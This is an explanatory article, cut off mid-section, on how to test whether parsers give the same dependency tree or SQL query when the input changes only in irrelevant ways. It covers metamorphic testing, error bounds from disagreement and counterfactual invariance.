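# Consistency of parser output when the input changes only in irrelevant ways

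## What does it mean for a parser to be consistent?

A parser is a program that takes a text and returns a structure, such as a tree that shows how the words of a sentence depend on one another, a database query that fetches the answer to a question, or a logical formula. *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation* (Kakkonen, 2007) notes that parsing is seldom a goal in itself. Parsers mostly work inside larger systems, where the next component takes the parser's structure as its input.

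A parser is consistent when it returns the same structure for two texts that differ only in ways that should not affect that structure. Replacing one year with another in a sentence is a simple case, because the grammar stays the same.

### Dependency trees

A parser might analyse the sentence "She left Paris in 1984" correctly, but if the year changes to 1762, link the year to *Paris*, as if the sentence were about a place called "Paris in 1762". In both versions, the year is when she left. The table gives both analyses of this invented example.

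| Word | Part of speech | Some features | Head and relation with 1984 | Head and relation with 1762 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | PRON | Case=Nom, Number=Sing | left, nsubj | left, nsubj |
| left | VERB | Tense=Past | ROOT, root | ROOT, root |
| Paris | PROPN | Number=Sing | left, obj | left, obj |
| in | ADP | none | the year, case | the year, case |
| 1984 / 1762 | NUM | NumForm=Digit, NumType=Card | **left, obl** | **Paris, nmod** |

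Each analysis is a dependency tree, in which a labelled link connects each word, the dependent, to another word, its head. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Dependency Parsing*, give three conditions for these links to form a tree: one designated root has no incoming link, every other node has exactly one, and a unique path leads from the root to each node. Universal Dependencies' *Syntax* guidelines add a notional ROOT above the main word of the sentence, so a sentence of five words has exactly five links. Because every word must have a head, a parser has to pick one even when the evidence is unclear, and if it makes a mistake, the result is a wrong link rather than a missing one.

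The labels in the table come from Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme for annotating the grammar of many languages in the same way. de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Dependencies*, set out its three layers:

- Part-of-speech tags, 17 in all, give the class of each word, such as VERB, PROPN for a proper noun, ADP for a preposition or postposition, and NUM for a numeral.
- Morphological features record properties such as tense, number and case. The shared inventory has 24 of them, and individual languages may add more.
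- Grammatical relations, 37 in all, label the links. In the example *nsubj* marks the subject, *obj* the object and *case* the preposition.

UD makes content words the heads and attaches function words to them, so *in* depends on the year and the year depends on the verb. Of the remaining two labels, *obl* marks a noun phrase (or a year standing in for one) that modifies a predicate without being its subject or object, and *nmod* marks one that modifies another noun. In an example from de Marneffe and colleagues, "in a day" is *obl* when it modifies the verb *destroyed* and *nmod* when it modifies the noun *destruction*. So when the year's head changes from *left* to *Paris*, its label changes from *obl* to *nmod*.

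The year's tag doesn't determine where it attaches in the sentence. According to *Date and Time in Universal Dependencies* (Zeman, 2021), dates most often modify the clause but can appear wherever a noun phrase can, and a year written in digits should have the tag NUM in all of these positions. A parser therefore has to work out the attachment from the other words, which are identical in the two versions of the sentence.

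### Semantic parsing

Some parsers output syntactic trees, while a semantic parser turns a sentence into an expression of its meaning that a computer can act on. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) describes how semantic parsers in voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri convert a request into an intent (get directions, say) with slots for details such as the destination.

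Another common target is SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Given the question "Which employees joined after 2015?" and a table of employees, a semantic parser might return:

`SELECT name FROM employees WHERE year_joined > 2015`

The query selects the *name* column and keeps only the rows where the joining year is later than 2015. If the year in the question changes to 2009, only the number in the query should change. If "Which employees" becomes "Which members of staff", the query should stay the same. A parser that filtered on *year_joined* for 2015 and on *birth_year* for 2009 would make the same kind of mistake as the one with the year in the Paris example, but here the user would get a wrong list of names.

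### Gold output and the usual scores

Researchers check whether a parser is right by comparing its output with the gold output, a structure that people have produced or checked. For dependency parsing, the gold trees come from treebanks, which are collections of annotated sentences. Jurafsky and Martin explain that annotators either build the trees themselves or correct a parser's output. Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks* page lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages for the November 2025 release.

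Three scores recur in the literature, and all of them measure correctness.

- The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words that have the correct head.
- The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share of words that have both the correct head and the correct relation label.
- Exact match, also called complete match, is the share of sentences whose whole tree is correct.

In a 20-word sentence, each link counts for 5 percentage points of the attachment score. A parser that gets one head wrong scores 95% on UAS and zero on exact match for that sentence. If it finds all 20 heads but mislabels one link, UAS is 100% and LAS is 95%, and the tree counts as an exact match only if labels are ignored.

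UAS and exact match can differ widely over a whole test set. If a parser makes 100 wrong links in 100 sentences of 20 words each, its UAS is 95%, because 1,900 of the 2,000 links are right. Its exact match is 0% if every sentence contains one error, but 95% if the errors fill five sentences and leave the rest entirely right. Real parsers fall somewhere between these extremes. On an English UD treebank, Cai and colleagues measured a UAS of 91.76% and an exact match of 63.88% for the biaffine parser, a well-known design. A rival design had almost the same UAS, 91.81%, but its exact match was about two points higher. These figures are from 2022 and describe older parsers, so they are a poor guide to the scores of current systems. The gap between the two scores comes from how errors are spread over sentences, so a better parser narrows it only by making fewer errors or concentrating them in fewer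 sentences.

The strictness of an exact match depends on what is compared. Kalpakchi and Boye (2021), in *Minor changes make a difference*, counted a tree as correct only if all its relation labels, part-of-speech tags and morphological features also matched those of the gold tree. For SQL, an evaluator can compare the text of the query with a gold query, or run both queries and compare the results.

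### Consistency defined

Consistency describes how a parser's outputs compare with each other, while attachment scores and exact match compare each output with its gold structure. Kalpakchi and Boye replaced the years in real sentences with random four-digit numbers and expected a consistent parser to return the same tree for every version of a sentence, whether or not that tree was the gold one.

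In symbols, let *x* be an input, *f* the parser and *g* an irrelevant edit, meaning a change that should not alter the structure the parser has to report. The criterion is that *f*(*g*(*x*)) equals *f*(*x*) once the edited words are mapped onto each other. Writing *m* for that mapping:

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *m*(*f*(*x*))

In the Paris example, *m* replaces 1984 with 1762 in the tree for the 1984 sentence. It does not change any head, relation label, part-of-speech tag or feature, so the equation fails if the two trees differ in any of these. Without the mapping, no parser could pass, because the two trees contain different numbers. For the SQL question, *m* replaces 2015 with 2009 in the query.

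Correctness needs one more symbol. Let *y*(*x*) be the gold output for *x*. The parser is correct on *x* if *f*(*x*) = *y*(*x*), and to call the edit irrelevant is to claim that *y*(*g*(*x*)) = *m*(*y*(*x*)). Suppose now that the parser is correct on both versions. Then

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *y*(*g*(*x*)) = *m*(*y*(*x*)) = *m*(*f*(*x*))

and the parser is consistent on this pair. The implication does not run backwards, because a parser can make the same mistake twice. Read the other way round, though, the derivation is useful: if the two outputs differ after mapping, at least one of them must be wrong, and one can know this without having a gold tree for either sentence. It also follows that a perfectly consistent parser gets a batch (an original together with its edited versions) either entirely right or entirely wrong.

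Both consequences depend on the edit actually being irrelevant. They also assume that each input has a single correct structure. UD's guidelines are meant to ensure this for trees, but several SQL queries can be correct for the same question. If the database stores whole years, `year_joined > 2015` and `year_joined >= 2016` select the same employees. A parser that wrote the first condition for one wording of the question and the second for another would be right both times, though the text of its queries would differ. Whether that counts as inconsistency depends on which differences the evaluator chooses to ignore.

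For trees, the easiest way to list the possible combinations is by whether the parser got the original sentence (here, the 1984 version) right.

| | Original parsed correctly | Original parsed wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | Both years hang from *left* as *obl*. | Both years hang from *Paris* as *nmod*. |
| **Inconsistent** | 1984 hangs from *left*, 1762 from *Paris*. | 1984 hangs from *Paris*, 1762 from *She*. |

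On an ordinary test set that contained only the 1984 sentence, both parsers in the left-hand column would get full marks, so their scores would not distinguish them. Both parsers in the right-hand column would fail, although one makes the same mistake whatever the year (its matching wrong trees form what Kalpakchi and Boye call a cluster of errors) and the other makes a new mistake with each year.

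Two trees can have the same score and still differ. If a parser gives the wrong head to the third word of a 20-word sentence in one version and to the seventeenth in another, UAS is 95% both times, but the trees differ in two places. Averages over a treebank hide even more differences. When Kalpakchi and Boye swapped the years, the standard scores moved by less than one percentage point, but many individual trees changed.

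Consistency has the practical advantage of depending less on annotation conventions than correctness does. Zeman found in 2021 that the annotation of dates in UD treebanks was far from uniform and that no general guideline settled it. In "May 15, 2015", Zeman would attach the year to the month, whereas an earlier proposal by Nathan Schneider and Amir Zeldes attaches it to the day. A parser that always picks the day is consistent under either rule, though correct only under the earlier proposal. The convention still matters indirectly, because a parser that learns from treebanks in which annotators disagree may well pick up their disagreement.

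### Repeatability, retraining and damaged input

When testing a parser, it is easy to confuse consistency with several similar-sounding properties. One is repeatability, which is whether the parser gives the same output when it runs twice on the same input. A language model that chooses its words partly at random may write a different query the second time it receives the same question. With such a model, a change in output after an edit may have nothing to do with the edit.

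Stability under retraining differs from consistency because the input stays fixed while the parser changes. Cai and colleagues retrained the biaffine parser with the same data and design, changing only the random seed that sets its starting point. On average, 3.67% of the test sentences went from a correct tree to an incorrect one. In the notation above, retraining changed *f*, whereas a consistency test holds *f* fixed and varies *x*. Such a test would not have detected this difference, and each of the two trained parsers could in principle have been perfectly consistent.

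Consistency also differs from robustness in the sense of coping with damaged input, such as misspelt words, missing words or broken grammar. Kakkonen treats robustness as a separate criterion from the correctness of the analyses in parser evaluation. Damage can remove the information that determines the structure. If *left* drops out of the example, leaving "She Paris in 1984", we can't fairly expect the original tree, so it makes sense to measure how much of the analysis survives. Changing 1984 to 1762 removes no such information. Both sentences are well formed and have the same grammar, so the whole tree should survive. Researchers use the term loosely, however, and Kalpakchi and Boye themselves refer to the "robustness" of pretrained parsers when they explain why consistent output matters.

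## Why does consistency matter if the output may still be wrong?

A consistent parser may repeat the same mistake, but consistency is still worth measuring for two reasons. First, a program that uses the parser's output can often handle an error that is always the same. Second, differences between outputs reveal errors even in text that has no gold output.

### Working around a stable error

Kalpakchi and Boye came to the subject after building a system that generates reading-comprehension questions from dependency trees produced by a pretrained parser. They thought it unrealistic to assume that such a parser makes no errors, so they assumed only that its errors are consistent. If they are, a developer can still find useful patterns in the trees, even if the patterns make little linguistic sense.

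An invented rule for a history quiz shows what depends on this assumption:

*If a verb has a subject, an object and a year attached to it as* obl*, ask "When did [subject] [verb] [object]?" and give the year as the answer.*

From the correct tree for "She left Paris in 1984", the rule produces "When did she leave Paris?" with the answer 1984.

Suppose the parser always makes the same error, attaching the year to *Paris* as *nmod*. The rule then never fires. The developer notices this on the first few test sentences, looks at the trees and adds a second pattern, in which the year is an *nmod* of the verb's object. The question now appears for 1984, 1762 and any other year. The second pattern describes the grammar incorrectly, but it works because the error is predictable.

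If the error is unstable, the parser might attach 1984 to *left* and 1762 to *Paris*. The original rule works for 1984, so a developer who tests it on sentences about recent decades sees nothing wrong. But the rule produces no question and no error message on a text about the eighteenth century. Adding the second pattern fixes the rule for 1762, but the parser might attach another year to *She*, and the developer can't know how many more patterns the rule needs. Kalpakchi and Boye suspect that UD treebanks lean towards the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, which would make such failures likely in history texts. Differences between trees are harmless in parts of the sentence that the rule never examines.

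Even when an error is stable, the workaround can fully repair it only if the parser doesn't also build the same structure for other kinds of sentence. In "The novel describes Paris in 1762", the year does belong to *Paris*, and the second pattern would produce the silly question "When did the novel describe Paris?" If the parser builds the same structure for both kinds of sentence, no rule that reads only the tree can tell them apart.

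Some users can't adapt their rules at all. Kalpakchi and Boye mention two other projects that used UD trees, one to extract rules of grammatical agreement and one to score how well formed machine-generated text is. Both teams trained their own, more robust parsers. Scoring text this way relies on correct trees, because a consistent parsing error could lower the score for the same good construction every time.

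A stable error can also harm the same people every time. If an office turns letters into records with a parser that always reads 03/04/1984 as 4 March, applicants who write the day first get the wrong date of birth in their records, and writing again doesn't help. Consistency makes this error harder to discover, because an erratic parser would at least produce two conflicting records for the same person, which a clerk might notice.

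### Testing without a gold output

The second reason for measuring consistency, that differing outputs reveal an error, comes from software testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, turned this observation into a method for programs that have no test oracle, or practical way to decide whether an output is right. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Checking that a route is the shortest is hard, but if the links work in both directions, the shortest distance from B to A must equal the one from A to B. Similarly, swapping two equations in a linear system must not change the solution. Chen and colleagues built these follow-up tests from tests that a program had apparently passed, assuming it still contained errors.

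Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the standard definition. A metamorphic relation is an implication between a relation *R*ᵢ on inputs and a relation *R*ₒ on outputs:

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ))

A test reports a violation when the inputs satisfy *R*ᵢ but the outputs do not satisfy *R*ₒ. For the Paris sentences, *R*ᵢ holds if the two inputs differ only in the year, and *R*ₒ holds if the trees match once the years are mapped onto each other. This is the criterion *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *m*(*f*(*x*)) in another notation.

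The method makes large tests practical because nobody has to write a gold query for each new case. Ma and Wang (2020), in *MT-TEQL*, started with 1,034 questions from a benchmark for SQL parsers and generated 62,430 test cases by rewording the questions or rearranging the databases. For instance, they put "tell me" in front of a question or shuffled the columns of a table. They counted an error whenever the parser's query changed. They still needed the original gold queries for some edits, because a column is safe to delete only if the correct query doesn't use it.

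*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to language processing more generally with CheckList, a method for testing a model on one capability at a time. Its invariance tests make changes that should not affect the output, such as replacing place names in tweets to airlines when a program classifies the tweets as positive or negative. Three commercial services failed 7.0%, 20.8% and 14.8% of the place-name tests. The services date from 2019 and 2020, so these percentages are of historical interest, but the test needs no labelled tweets and works just as well on a current system.

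Consistency checks also work where people can't judge the answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions. Even a weaker player can see that at least one of those evaluations is wrong.

### How much error does disagreement prove?

Disagreement within a batch also gives a minimum for the number of errors. Suppose that every version of a sentence in the batch has the same correct structure after mapping. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong and *d* the probability that two outputs drawn from the batch differ. Two correct outputs are always identical, so two outputs can differ only if the first is wrong, the second is wrong, or both are. The probability of this is at most the sum of the two individual probabilities:

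*d* ≤ *e* + *e*, and therefore *e* ≥ *d*/2

The same reasoning applies to two classifiers that read the same unlabelled text. *Co-Validation* (Madani, Pennock and Flake, 2004) showed that the rate at which the classifiers disagree gives a lower bound on their error. *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022) notes that two networks can disagree at any rate between zero and twice their error rate. In its experiments, the disagreement rate was very close to the error rate, but the networks differed in the random seed used for training, so the finding doesn't automatically carry over to a single parser that reads edited sentences.

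A batch with many versions allows a stronger bound. All the correct outputs are identical, so they all belong to one set of identical outputs, and there can't be more of them than the largest set contains. If the largest set makes up a share *s* of the batch, then

*e* ≥ 1 − *s*

If the largest set of matching outputs contains 30 of the 50, at least 20 outputs, or 40%, are wrong. The pairwise bound is weaker. If the other 20 outputs all agree with each other, two different outputs picked at random disagree with a probability of 49%, which only proves an error rate of at least 24.5%. If those 20 outputs are all different, the bound rises to about 32%. The pairwise bound can never exceed the bound from the largest set, because it must hold even when the largest set is correct, and the error rate is then exactly 1 − *s*.

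The pairwise bound is still useful when each original has only one edited version. If 180 of 1,000 such pairs disagree, at least 180 of the 2,000 outputs, or 9%, are wrong.

In Kalpakchi and Boye's most fragmented batch, one can tell from the inconsistency alone that most of the trees are wrong. The batch consists of a single English sentence with different years, and they list ten sets of identical trees that together cover 46 of the 50 versions. The largest set has eight trees, so at most eight of the 46 can be right and at least 38, or 83%, must be wrong. The gold tree showed that the parser had in fact got every version wrong.

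Both bounds are minimums, and neither shows which set is correct. The largest set may be wrong, as it was in that batch. When all outputs agree, both bounds are zero, but the true error rate could be anything up to 100%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) proves a similar limit for models that judge pairs of claims, only one of which is true. Two models that both accept both claims must share an error, but if they accept the same claim and reject the other, they may both be right or both be wrong. It is impossible to tell which from unlabelled verdicts, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave every observation unchanged.

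These bounds no longer hold when the edit is relevant or the question has more than one correct answer, as often happens in automated tests. Cho and colleagues examined 967 violations by hand and judged only 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of a false alarm was a faulty edit, such as a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Others arose because a question had several good answers. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity". The disagreement rate from unchecked edits is therefore only an upper limit on the disagreement that proves an error, and half of that rate is not a safe minimum for the error rate.

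### Parsers on unannotated text

Researchers applied similar reasoning to syntactic parsers well before current language models. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Parser Robustness* (2005), Bigert, Sjöbergh and colleagues studied how much accuracy a parser loses on misspelled text. They ran five Swedish parsers on 100,000 words, then ran them again after adding artificial typing errors. They used only misspellings that did not form another real word, so that the intended analysis would stay the same.

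Bigert and colleagues compare the correct analysis of each word with the parser's analyses of it in the clean text and in the misspelled text. They distinguish five cases, using *a* for the correct analysis and *b* and *c* for different wrong ones.

| Case | Correct | Clean text | Misspelled text | Do the parser's outputs agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | a | a | a | Yes |
| aab | a | a | b | No |
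| aba | a | b | a | No |
| abb | a | b | b | Yes |
| abc | a | b | c | No |

Someone without annotated text can observe only the last column, which mixes aaa with abb, the repeated error. To deal with this, Bigert and colleagues estimated the relative loss of accuracy rather than accuracy itself. Let *A* be accuracy on clean text, *D* the share of words whose analysis changes, and *x* with a subscript the share of words in each case. Then

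loss = (*x*aab − *x*aba) / *A*, and *D* = *x*aab + *x*aba + *x*abc

The repeated errors in abb cancel out because the parser was already wrong on those words. Because *D* is at least as large as *x*aab − *x*aba, the loss can't exceed *D*/*A*. Bigert and colleagues also argue that the loss is at least half of *D*/*A*. This lower limit requires *x*aab ≥ 3*x*aba + *x*abc, which holds for parsers with an accuracy above about 67%, under their assumptions about how errors arise.

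The method was checked on smaller, annotated texts. With 5% of the words misspelled, the Malt parser changed its analysis of 8.7% of the words. Its accuracy on clean text was 79%, so the predicted loss was between 5.5% and 11%, and the actual loss was 6.1%. For GTA, a rule-based parser, the predicted loss was between 2.9% and 5.7%, and the actual loss was 4.2%. The estimates are good, but they require the parser's accuracy on clean text, *A*, which has to be measured against gold annotations.

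Kakkonen (2008), in *Robustness Evaluation of Two CCG, a PCFG and a Link Grammar Parsers*, applied the idea to four English parsers. Annotating clean and misspelled sentences in every parser's format would have taken a huge amount of work, so Kakkonen counted a parser as robust if it returned the same analysis for both versions. The parsers' scores fell sharply as the number of misspelled words rose. Kakkonen had noted in an earlier thesis that unannotated text is practical because it works with many kinds of parser, without anyone having to convert their outputs to a particular treebank's format. But Kakkonen's score, unlike the loss that Bigert and colleagues estimated, counts a repeated wrong tree as a success.

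### A parser that always returns the same tree

The main objection to consistency as a measure of quality is that a parser can be perfectly consistent even if its trees are nearly always wrong. For example, a program could make the first word the root and attach every other word to the word before it. It would return the same tree for all sentences of the same length, so replacing a year, a name or any other single word would have no effect.

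Useful systems can have a milder form of the same problem. Kalpakchi and Boye trained one parser on text in which they had replaced every four-digit number with the token NNNN. If the same replacement happens before parsing, versions of a sentence that differ only in the year become identical, so the parser can't treat them differently. The parser still parsed only 36.7% of the English training sentences correctly.

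*GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) presents a system that lets people ask questions about how an image classifier makes its decisions, such as what share of bedroom images contain both a bed and a wall. A language model, Gemma 2 9B, turns each question into an SQL query. Vasu and Mangannavar fine-tuned the model on 50,000 synthetic examples and compared it with a baseline of regular expressions (regex), hand-written text patterns that select a query based on fixed trigger words.

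They measured correctness on 500 questions by comparing each query's results with the gold results. To measure consistency, they made two paraphrases of each question whose query ran successfully, one with synonyms and one with wordier phrasing, and counted how often the results stayed identical. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the pairwise bound to their figures.

| System | Correct results | Same results after paraphrase | Actual error rate | Minimum error rate from disagreement |
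|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B | 95.2% | 94.1% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Regex baseline | 74.4% | 95.0% | 25.6% | 2.5% |

The regex baseline scores marginally better on consistency, although its error rate is more than five times as high. The actual error rates are for the original questions, while the bound averages over originals and paraphrases, but this difference can't explain a gap between 2.5% and 25.6%. Most of the baseline's wrong answers must have stayed the same when the wording changed.

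The reason is probably that the patterns ignore most of the sentence. Vasu and Mangannavar attribute the baseline's high scores on some related tests, such as adding superfluous words, to "deafness to syntax" rather than any understanding of language. Their remark isn't about the consistency score, but it fits here too, because one of the two paraphrases also adds words. If a paraphrase keeps the trigger words, the baseline selects the same query as before, whether or not that query is correct. It is less consistent when a synonym replaces a trigger word, because it may then select a different, incorrect query.

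Repeated errors are also common in more capable systems. Cho and colleagues ran about 561,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, all now well behind the frontier, covering question answering, inference, sentiment and relations between entities. By the datasets' labels, the answer to the original input was wrong in roughly 37% of the tests, yet nearly three quarters of those tests passed the metamorphic check. This overstates the problem for relations, where only one of several possible answers is labeled correct, but wrong answers that passed still made up between 13% and 23% of the tests in each of the other three tasks. *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) states the general rule that the absence of violations does not guarantee that a program has no faults.

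### Reliability, validity and tests that demand a change

Measurement theory has long distinguished reliability from validity, which the objection conflates. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement stays the same when it should, and validity is the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows 3 kg too much is reliable, and its owner can subtract the 3 kg. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is just as consistent, but its readings can't be corrected because they don't depend on the temperature. The quiz rule dealt with an error like the scale's, whereas the program that attaches every word to the one before it is closer to the thermometer.

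Classical test theory doesn't count the stuck thermometer as reliable. It defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things measured. The thermometer's readings don't vary, so this share is undefined. A parser that gave every sentence the same tree would still count as consistent, because parser consistency depends only on the outputs within a batch, not on whether sentences with different structures receive different trees.

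The remedy is to pair each test in which the output should stay the same with one in which it should change. For the question "Which employees joined after 2015?", one can pair a test that changes the year with one that replaces *after* with *before*, which should turn the "greater than" sign into "less than". A parser that looks only for the words *employees* and *joined* and a number handles the new year but misses the change to *before*. For dependency trees, one could compare "She left the house in 1984" with "She left the house built in 1984", where the year should attach to *built* instead of *left*.

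CheckList includes tests of this type, called directional expectation tests. Ribeiro and colleagues applied both types to two models, BERT and RoBERTa, that decide whether two questions are duplicates. When they changed the same name in both questions, the answer should have stayed the same, but BERT failed 11.8% of the tests and RoBERTa failed 9.4%. When they changed the name in only one question, the two were no longer duplicates, but BERT missed this in 35.1% of the tests and RoBERTa in 30.1%. A program that always answered "duplicate" would pass every test of the first type and fail every test of the second.

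Tests that require a change have the opposite weakness. If any difference counted as a success, a program that returned a random tree would pass nearly all of them, but it would fail almost every invariance test. Cho and colleagues' catalogue of 191 metamorphic relations contains many that require only a difference, for instance after swapping *before* and *after*. For a parser, the expected change is often known exactly, so the test can require that particular change and no other. In the SQL example, the comparison sign should flip while the table, the column and the year stay the same. Passing such a test still doesn't show that the query is right, because a parser that wrongly filtered on *birth_year* could change the year and flip the sign correctly but return the wrong employees each time.

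## Which edits should leave the output unchanged?

Which edits should leave the output unchanged depends on what the parser reports, because an edit can preserve a text's meaning while changing its grammatical structure, or the reverse. Take the invented sentence "The committee approved the plan in 1984". The passive version, "The plan was approved by the committee in 1984", describes the same event but has a different dependency tree. *Plan* changes from object to subject, *committee* moves from subject into a prepositional phrase, and *was* is added as an auxiliary. Replacing 1984 with 1776 in the original sentence changes the claim but leaves every link in the tree the same.

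A semantic parser should produce the same query when a question is rephrased in the passive, because the question still asks for the same rows of the database. If the year in the question changes, the new year has to appear in the query.

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, count Universal Dependencies among the "shallower" representations, which keep attributes of the original wording. Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, measured how much rewording changes the grammar. They had a language model write new versions of questions from two SQL benchmarks, Spider and BIRD, that were supposed to ask for the same data. They then scored each version's grammatical similarity to the original, with 1 as the maximum. The mean was 0.70 for Spider and 0.65 for BIRD. The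 score probably overstates the similarity, because half of it compares trees by their number of subtrees and ignores their shapes.

### Edits and outputs

The table compares common edits across four kinds of output. A logical form is a formula such as `employee(x) AND joined(x) > 2015`. JSON is a text format that stores a record as named fields, for example `{"city": "Paris", "year": 1984}`. The schema is the description of tables and columns that a parser receives with the question.

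"Same" means the output should not change. "Predictable" means it should change in a way that can be worked out from the edit. "May change" means a correct parser could return a different structure, so a difference doesn't show that the parser made an error.

| Edit | Dependency tree | SQL query | Logical form | JSON record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New number or name | Predictable: new word, same links and labels | Predictable: new value | Predictable: new constant | Predictable: new field value |
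| Comma added or removed | Predictable: one node more or fewer, later words shift | Same | Same | Same, but predictable in copied fields |
| Misspelling | Predictable for a slip inside one word; may change if the grammar suffers | Same, unless the word is a value to look up | Same, unless the word is a name | Same, but may change in copied fields |
| Synonym | Predictable if the new word has the same grammar; otherwise may change | Same | Same | Same, but predictable in copied fields |
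| Full paraphrase | May change | Same result, though the query text may differ | Same, or a logically equivalent formula | Same, but may change in copied fields |
| Reordered schema | Does not apply | Same, but `SELECT *` returns its columns in the new order | Same | Same, since the order of fields carries no meaning |

For several edits, whether the tree should stay the same depends on how carefully someone makes them. "She exited Paris" has the same tree as "She left Paris" apart from the verb, but in "She departed from Paris", *Paris* is no longer the verb's object. Changing *Ann* to *Mary Ann* adds a node to the tree, so a simple test should replace names only with names that have the same number of words.

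Learner errors show why some misspellings should change the parse and others should not. *Universal Dependencies for Learner Russian* (Rozovskaya, 2024) provides separate trees for 500 learner sentences and their corrected versions. Separate trees make sense because a wrong ending or a missing word can change the grammar. Swapping two letters in an otherwise correct sentence doesn't have this effect.

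The exceptions for JSON concern fields that repeat a passage from the text word for word. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, faced the same problem with SQuAD, a benchmark whose answers are spans of the accompanying passages. When they replaced words with synonyms, they told the rewriting model not to change the answer span, because otherwise the expected answer would have changed. A test of a system that fills in JSON records needs either the same restriction or a rule for updating the expected field.

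### When the output should change predictably

In the criterion from the first section, *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *m*(*f*(*x*)), *g* is the edit and *m* is the matching change to the output. The criterion requires the parser to be equivariant, which means that its output changes predictably with the edit. Invariance is the special case in which *m* leaves the output unchanged.

An extra comma is a good example because many programs store a dependency tree as a list of word positions. Each word has a number and is listed with the number of its head, or with 0 if it is the root. Here is "She left Paris in 1984" without and with a comma after *Paris*.

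| Word | Position before | Head before | Position after | Head after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Paris | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| in | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 1984 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The comma takes position 4. A program that compared the two columns of heads would report a difference at *in*, whose head has gone from 5 to 6. But *in* still depends on the year, and only the numbering has moved. The mapping *m* corrects for this by adding 1 to every position above 3, for heads as well as dependents:

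*s*(*k*) = *k* if *k* ≤ 3, and *s*(*k*) = *k* + 1 if *k* > 3

A link from head *h* to dependent *d* becomes a link from *s*(*h*) to *s*(*d*) with the same label. The comma needs its own link, which *m* can add by rule or the evaluator can ignore.

Søgaard, de Lhoneux and Augenstein (2018) used this kind of edit to test dependency parsers in *Nightmare at test time*. In Stanford dependencies, the annotation scheme they used, a full stop always attaches to the root of the sentence, and a comma attaches either to the root or to the word on its left. No word attaches to a punctuation mark, so adding or deleting marks leaves the rest of the tree unchanged. They inserted commas and full stops at random positions with a set probability, and in a separate test they removed all commas and full stops.

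An added comma that attaches to the root can create crossing links, for example if it lands between *the* and *house* in a sentence whose main verb comes later. Some parsers, including two of the five in the study, can only build trees without crossings. They can't produce the expected tree in such cases, so part of their failures on this edit comes from their design.

The other weak point is that punctuation sometimes determines a sentence's structure. Removing the comma from "Call me, Ada" changes it from a request for Ada to phone into a request to be called Ada. Søgaard and colleagues justify their edits by citing evidence that people read well despite odd punctuation. That is a fair argument for most random commas, but it doesn't cover cases like this one.

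Editing one word can also predictably change several parts of the output. If a JSON record has one field for the year and another for the century, changing 1984 to 1762 in the input should change both. The tester has to write down the rules for such changes before looking at the outputs, because someone can invent a rule afterwards to fit almost any pair of outputs.

### Counterfactual invariance

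Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal definition of what it means for a program to ignore something irrelevant. They consider programs that predict a label from a text, such as the star rating that goes with a film review. Let *X* be the text and *Z* a property that should not influence the prediction, for instance the film's genre. *X*(*z*) is the text that would have existed if *Z* had had the value *z* and all else had been equal. If *f* is the program, counterfactual invariance requires it to give the same prediction whichever two values, *z* and *z*′, one compares:

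*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′))

A program meets this requirement if it would have predicted the same rating had the film belonged to another genre, except in cases with probability zero. It violates the requirement if its rating changes when the name of Adam Sandler, a comedy actor, is replaced with that of Hugh Grant, who is known for romances.

In the Paris sentence, *Z* is the year. The year test fits the definition exactly if one compares only the links, labels, tags and features, not the words. For SQL the definition is too strict, because the query has to contain the year. Deleting all values before comparing the queries would make the test fit again, but it would no longer detect a parser that copied the wrong number, so equivariance is the better requirement here.

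Under this definition, the counterfactual text also changes any other parts that *Z* influences, which a simple swap can miss. If the original says that she flew out of Paris in 1984, a counterfactual sentence about 1762 would not mention flying. Swapping only the year gives an absurd sentence. The grammar is intact, so the parse tree should not change, but a language model that fills in a JSON record might reasonably mark the date as doubtful.

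According to Veitch and colleagues, each analyst has to judge which dependencies are "spurious" in a particular application. Using the genre to predict a rating may be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. Whether a parser should correct a misspelt city in a JSON record also depends on the purpose. An archivist transcribing letters would want to keep the misspelling, while a travel agency would want to correct it. No table can settle such cases unless the record's purpose is specified.

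### Is changing a year always harmless?

Kalpakchi and Boye found years to swap by searching English, Swedish, Russian and Ukrainian sentences for four digits with a space on either side. They changed only the first such number in each sentence, and drew the 50 replacements from the integers between 1100 and 2100. If the same number appeared again in the sentence, they replaced it there too, so that repeated mentions of a year still matched.

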